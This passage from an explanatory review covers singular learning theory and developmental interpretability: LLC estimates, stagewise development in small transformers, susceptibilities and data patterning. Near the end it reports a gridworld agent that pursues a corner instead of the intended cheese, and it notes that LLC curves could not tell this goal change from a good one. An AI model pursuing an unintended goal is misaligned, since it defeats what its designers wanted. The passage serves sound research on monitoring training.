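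Murfet replied by distinguishing two kinds of transition. A Bayesian transition is a first-order phase transition in the physicist's sense if one treats the posterior as a Boltzmann distribution, which assigns probabilities to states by their energy. A dynamical transition occurs when the training run only moves from one critical point to another. He agreed that the commenter's multi-part examples are dynamical transitions. Whether a Bayesian transition underlies any of them is a separate question, which he proposed to investigate with the comparison of LLCs described earlier.

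This settles the terminology, but Murfet allows that in larger systems a critical point may dominate training without producing a visible plateau. In the toy model, Chen and colleagues could check each plateau against a list of known critical points. No such list exists for a large network, so it is much harder to test whether a particular critical point dominates training. The commenter reasonably asks authors to say which meaning they intend, since an S-shaped curve alone is not evidence of a Bayesian transition or of any particular mechanism.

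### From Bayesian inference to SGD

Vanessa Kosoy thinks SLT is missing an account of how ideal Bayesian inference relates to SGD. She suggested extending SLT to SGD or to another tractable algorithm. Perhaps some geometric quantity governs how long a sampler takes to reach the posterior, much as the learning coefficient governs how much data learning needs. Such a quantity might explain why SGD stays at the 5-gon after the posterior has left it. The gap was still open when *Math for AI safety* (2026) described the theory as exact for Bayesian learning but not directly for SGD.

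Recent work explains why the same points should matter to both. In *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) studied networks whose activation function is a power, z^r. They proved that, for large enough r, the parameters where the network's output responds to the fewest independent changes are exactly those where some neuron is inactive or redundant. Gradient descent has fewer directions to move in near such points, and when the loss is quadratic the LLC is lower there too. But the theorem does not show that training goes to these points, and it applies only to very high powers, with r above 18 even for networks with one hidden layer and at most two neurons per layer.

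*Almost Bayesian* (2025) models SGD as diffusion through a fractal landscape and uses the learning coefficient to relate SGD's long-run behaviour to Bayesian statistics. Developmental interpretability also needs an account of the order in which structures form during a finite run. Larsson's candidate mechanism, described earlier, concerns drift towards lower LLCs among solutions with zero loss, whereas in the toy model the LLC rises because the loss is falling. These two results are compatible, but neither implies the other.

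Tests of the hypothesis outside the original study have given mixed results. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends it to agents that learn from rewards, replacing the loss with regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward). As predicted, regret fell in steps while the estimated LLC rose. But the paper also notes that changing the prior can delay a Bayesian transition or remove it. This is awkward for the hypothesis because ordinary SGD has no explicit prior, so whether a training transition has a Bayesian antecedent can depend on a choice that played no part in the training.

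*Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) found the opposite pattern in the toy model itself, again with six features and two dimensions. The network was trained with Adam, a common variant of SGD, and the loss weighted some features more than others. The estimated LLC fell by a factor of 3.3 between the start of training and the main transition, at about step 250. The hypothesis compares two critical points, and the first measurement came from the network's initial weights, so this result does not refute it. But it shows that a change in the estimate can mark a transition without having the predicted sign. Anyone monitoring an unfamiliar network would face the same ambiguity, since they would not know whether the weights were near a critical point when they measured.

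## Does the same measure reveal stages of learning in transformers?

Plateaus in the estimated LLC divide the training of two small transformers into stages. These stages recur across random seeds, and most coincide with a recognisable change in the network. The evidence is correlational, though, and in some stages the LLC moves in a direction that existing theory does not explain.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. Wei is the fifth of its six authors, and Murfet is the last.

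### Two models and one procedure

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its attention heads let it draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. The first model in the study is a language model with about 3 million parameters. It has two layers of eight attention heads each and lacks the other layers transformers normally have. The team trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large collection of text.

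The second model has about 50,000 parameters and does linear regression. Each input is a list of pairs (x, y), where y equals t·x plus noise and t is a random vector drawn separately for each input. To predict the next y, the model must infer t from the earlier pairs. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model learns from its input while its weights stay fixed.

The team treated both models in the same way:

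1. Save the weights at many points in training and estimate the LLC at each one.
2. Fit a smooth curve through the estimates.
3. Compute the curve's slope against the logarithm of the training step, since changes slow down as training goes on.
4. Mark a stage boundary wherever the slope reaches zero or comes very close to it.
5. Look for changes in structure and behaviour within each stage.

The boundaries depend on the spacing of the saved weights, the amount of smoothing, whether the scale is logarithmic, and the threshold for "very close". Once someone has made these choices, a program can find the stages without further human judgement.

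### The language model's five stages

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Word-pair statistics |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | First half of the induction circuit |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Second half of the induction circuit |
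| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

At the end of stage LM1, the model's predictions were within 0.3 nats (the unit of the loss) of those made by counting which token tends to follow which. In stage LM2, the model began to use information about position. Deleting that information had made little difference in LM1 but raised the loss in LM2.

The induction circuit copies earlier patterns. If "the cat" has appeared once and the model reads "the" again, the circuit raises the probability of "cat". It needs previous-token heads in the first layer, which record the token before each position, and induction heads in the second layer, which use that record to find what followed the current token last time. The first-layer heads formed mainly in stage LM3 and the second-layer heads in stage LM4, when the model also became better at using its context.

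The match between stages and structure is looser than it appears in the table. Some first-layer heads already attended more to the previous token in LM2, and the two that became part of the circuit were still strengthening in LM4. The team also set the boundaries first and then looked for changes that matched them. With several measurements to choose from, something will change in almost any long stretch of training. Four more training runs, with different initial weights and a different order of data, all showed LM1 to LM4. This is good evidence that the shape of the LLC curve is reproducible, but it does not show that the curve's plateaus match structural changes better than other boundaries would.

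The estimates also describe a fairly wide region around the weights, whereas the LLC in Watanabe's theory is a limit for ever smaller errors. Hoogland and colleagues replaced the usual factor n/log n in the estimator with m/log m, where m is the number of examples in a batch, because the sampler works poorly with the usual factor on large datasets. For the language model m was 100, which makes the factor about 22. The rise of 26.4 in LM1 therefore means that the sampler's average excess loss grew by about 1.2 nats, as much as the model's loss fell in the whole of LM2.

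### The regression model

The regression model also went through five stages. In the first 1,000 steps it learned to always predict zero, the best guess for a model that doesn't use its context. It acquired in-context learning between steps 1,000 and 40,000, while the estimated LLC rose by 149.

During the next two stages, up to step 320,000, the model kept improving on typical inputs but became worse on unusually large ones. Many weights in its final normalisation layer, which rescales the signal before the output, went to zero. The estimated LLC fell by 12.3 and then by 44.1. The team found no significant change in the last stage, where the LLC rose by 3.56, less than the typical difference of 4.2 between repeated estimates.

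All five stages appeared in each of five training runs. Two of the four boundaries between stages are also clear from the loss curve, so here the LLC adds two that someone watching only the loss might miss. Hessian-based measures of curvature detected only one of the four.

### Why a falling LLC is a problem for the theory

In the Bayesian transitions described earlier, the posterior shifts to a solution with a lower loss but a higher LLC. In LM3 and in the regression model's third and fourth stages, the loss and the estimated LLC both fell. To leading order, the posterior should therefore have put more weight on the later solution at every sample size. By the test Murfet proposed for Bayesian transitions, these three stages should have no counterpart in the posterior.

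The two stages in which the regression model's LLC falls take up 280,000 of its 500,000 training steps. The theory of deep linear networks does not cover such stages, because it describes networks that learn increasingly complex approximations of the data. Hoogland and colleagues note that lowering the LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but they call a full account of these stages an open problem. Such an account would need to explain why SGD spent so long at the solution with higher free energy. Larsson's drift towards lower LLCs may be part of the explanation, although he derived it only for solutions with zero loss.

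In the regression model, once the normalisation weights are zero, the output depends on only a few internal dimensions, and many other parameters can vary without affecting it. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall. For LM3, they suggest only that the heads may be interacting.

### Wei's contribution and the assumptions at issue

The final version lists what each author did. Wei "advised on technical details including assumptions of LLC estimation" and assisted with writing. Murfet had the original idea of dividing training by degeneracy and coordinated the project. George Wang led the experiments on the language model, and Hoogland led those on the regression model.

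The assumptions that Wei advised on matter here because the LLC is defined at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. A sampler that starts on a slope should find lower losses nearby and return a negative estimate. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates by strengthening the pull that holds the sampler near its starting point. They find it surprising that this works far from a minimum, and speculate that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of some other, still unknown function that has a critical point at the current weights.

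SLT also assumes a loss based on the likelihood of independent observations, but a language model predicts every token in a passage from overlapping contexts. The team re-estimated the LLC of the regression model with a proper likelihood. The ranking of the saved weights stayed the same, and the values hardly changed except at the end of training. This second assumption therefore looks fairly harmless, but the first remains unexplained.

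### From phase transitions to stages

Timaeus found in its study of transformers that the changes were not always fast, so it replaced the term "phase transitions" with "developmental stages", borrowed from biology. LM4 lasts 8,500 steps, and the regression model's fourth stage lasts 194,000.

In the toy model of superposition, the network spends most of its time on plateaus, which are the phases, and jumps quickly between them. In the transformers, the plateaus are brief pauses between stages of prolonged change. Timaeus still described the changes as consistent with Bayesian phase transitions, but that description fits only the stages in which the LLC rises.

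The paper's successive titles became less specific about the findings and more cautious about their meaning. The first version was *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024). An accompanying post, *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, said that in-context learning emerges in "discrete, interpretable developmental stages". A workshop version by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, kept the word "discrete". The final title mentions degeneracy and stagewise development without stating how they are related. The final paper reports "suggestive evidence" for a link in its abstract, calls the stages approximate, and leaves to future work whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure.

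These results bear on the disagreement in the comments on the original agenda by Hoogland and colleagues. John Wentworth's argument for watching transitions depended on the transitions being sudden, but a weaker version also covers slow changes, because people can extrapolate only from what they measure. The regression model became fragile on large inputs while its ordinary loss kept improving, so someone watching only the loss would have had no warning, however slowly the fragility developed.

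That example also supports Vanessa Kosoy's doubt about making transitions central. The regression model's later stages matter because it generalises differently in them, which the team discovered by testing it on unusual inputs. The LLC curve showed when something was changing, but not what. Kosoy had another reason for wanting a theory of generalisation. She suggested that human behaviour comes from human values through some learning process, so a sufficiently general theory might help to infer the values from the behaviour. The study of stages does not address that possibility.

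Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, had proposed a simpler alternative, which is to run existing interpretability tests on weights saved throughout training. Hoogland agreed that the agenda's first phase would largely do this, and said the agenda differed mainly in its emphasis on SLT's transitions. The LLC's practical advantage is that it can detect a change before anyone knows which test to run.

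### Later work on heads, tokens and data

An LLC for the whole network cannot show where a change is happening. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, addressed this in the same two-layer language models. They froze all the weights outside one attention head and ran the sampler on that head. They could also compute the loss on a different kind of text, such as computer code.

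The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the types of head the team had identified by other means. In the second layer, heads with higher values tended to have memorised a larger number of common sequences, while induction heads had lower values. Two induction heads ended with almost the same value on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value on code. Switching that head off mainly harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters, as one would expect if it had specialised in code. This is better evidence than the original stage division, because the measurements led to a prediction that a separate experiment confirmed. Wang and colleagues cannot verify the absolute values, and they trust only the ranking of the heads.

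More recent work measures how a network responds to its data. A susceptibility describes how the measured slack in one part of a network, such as a head, would shift if a particular token in a particular context became slightly more common in training. Researchers can estimate it without retraining, from how two losses vary together while the sampler runs. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), by Gordon and colleagues, grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, and found 510 interpretable clusters, such as sentence boundaries and mathematical notation. Half of them matched features that a different interpretability method had found in a 70-million-parameter model, and the clusters remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. This work extends SLT's tools to much larger networks, but it reveals little about when a network learned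 the patterns it distinguishes.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) run the method in reverse. A small change dh in the training data shifts the measurements by dμ = χ dh, where χ is the table of susceptibilities, so one can choose a shift and solve for the smallest change in the data that should produce it. In the 3-million-parameter language model, this picked out a set of tokens associated with the induction circuit. They then trained four models at each of four weightings of these tokens. Induction heads almost never formed at a weight of zero. At a weight of four they formed earlier, and the models often had three instead of the usual one or two.

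The effect is large but not very surprising, since a model can predict many of the chosen tokens by copying. Removing them from the loss removes most of the benefit of learning to copy. The method's achievement was to find these tokens without being given a definition of copying.

A second experiment is closer to the problem of alignment. Small transformers learned to classify strings of brackets from data that fitted two rules equally well: accept a string if the brackets nest properly, or accept it if the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other, and added more of them. They trained 100 models on each version of the data and tested them on strings where the rules disagree:

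| Training data | Intended effect | Average score (1 = always follows nesting) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| Extra "almost nested" strings | Favour equal counts | 0.004 |
| Extra "almost equal" strings | Favour nesting | 0.497 |

Both changes worked in the intended direction. In the first, the LLC rose for the nesting solution and barely changed for the counting solution, as predicted. In the second, Wang and Murfet expected the LLC to rise for the counting solution, but it fell for both, and more for nesting. They suggest the changes to the data were too large for a theory of small shifts.

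The 2025 study of stages had no such interventions, but these ones change the data, so the change in the LLC could be a by-product. An "almost nested" string is a valid one with two extra closing brackets at the end, so adding many of them may directly reward accurate counting. Showing that degeneracy itself matters would require changing it while keeping such direct incentives the same.

Wei is not an author of the work on single heads or of *Patterning*. She also did not co-write *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, which comes closest to detecting an unwanted goal.

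### Has any result flagged a dangerous capability or value?

In a related study, an agent in a small grid is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which is often in the top-left corner but can be anywhere. In a typical run, the agent first moves up or left at random, then heads for the corner and takes the cheese only if it is on the way, and finally goes straight to the cheese. According to the study, if training had stopped in the middle phase, the agent would have been "misaligned", because it would have pursued the corner when its designers wanted it to pursue the cheese.

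The average estimated LLC over 25 trained agents was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The team chose the settings that most often produced two transitions, so these figures do not show how common such stages are. The LLC also did not identify the unwanted goal. It rose both when the agent began to seek the corner and when it began to seek the cheese, so someone monitoring only the curve could not have told the bad change from the good one. The researchers could calculate the agent's behaviour in every possible state because the grid has only 14,520 of them.

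The method would also be difficult to use for early warning. In the language model, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together in LM2, before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns. But the researchers knew which heads to examine because they had seen the finished circuit. They could also identify stage boundaries only in retrospect, since a plateau is recognisable only after the curve has started to move again. Murfet guessed in 2023 that the information needed to understand a new structure is present at the transition. Even if he is right, that would help people interpret a dangerous capability after it appears, but would not necessarily let them stop it from forming.

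Doubts about safety uses extend to mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count developmental interpretability among six research orientations in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They write that it is unclear whether the field's current methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle poorly.
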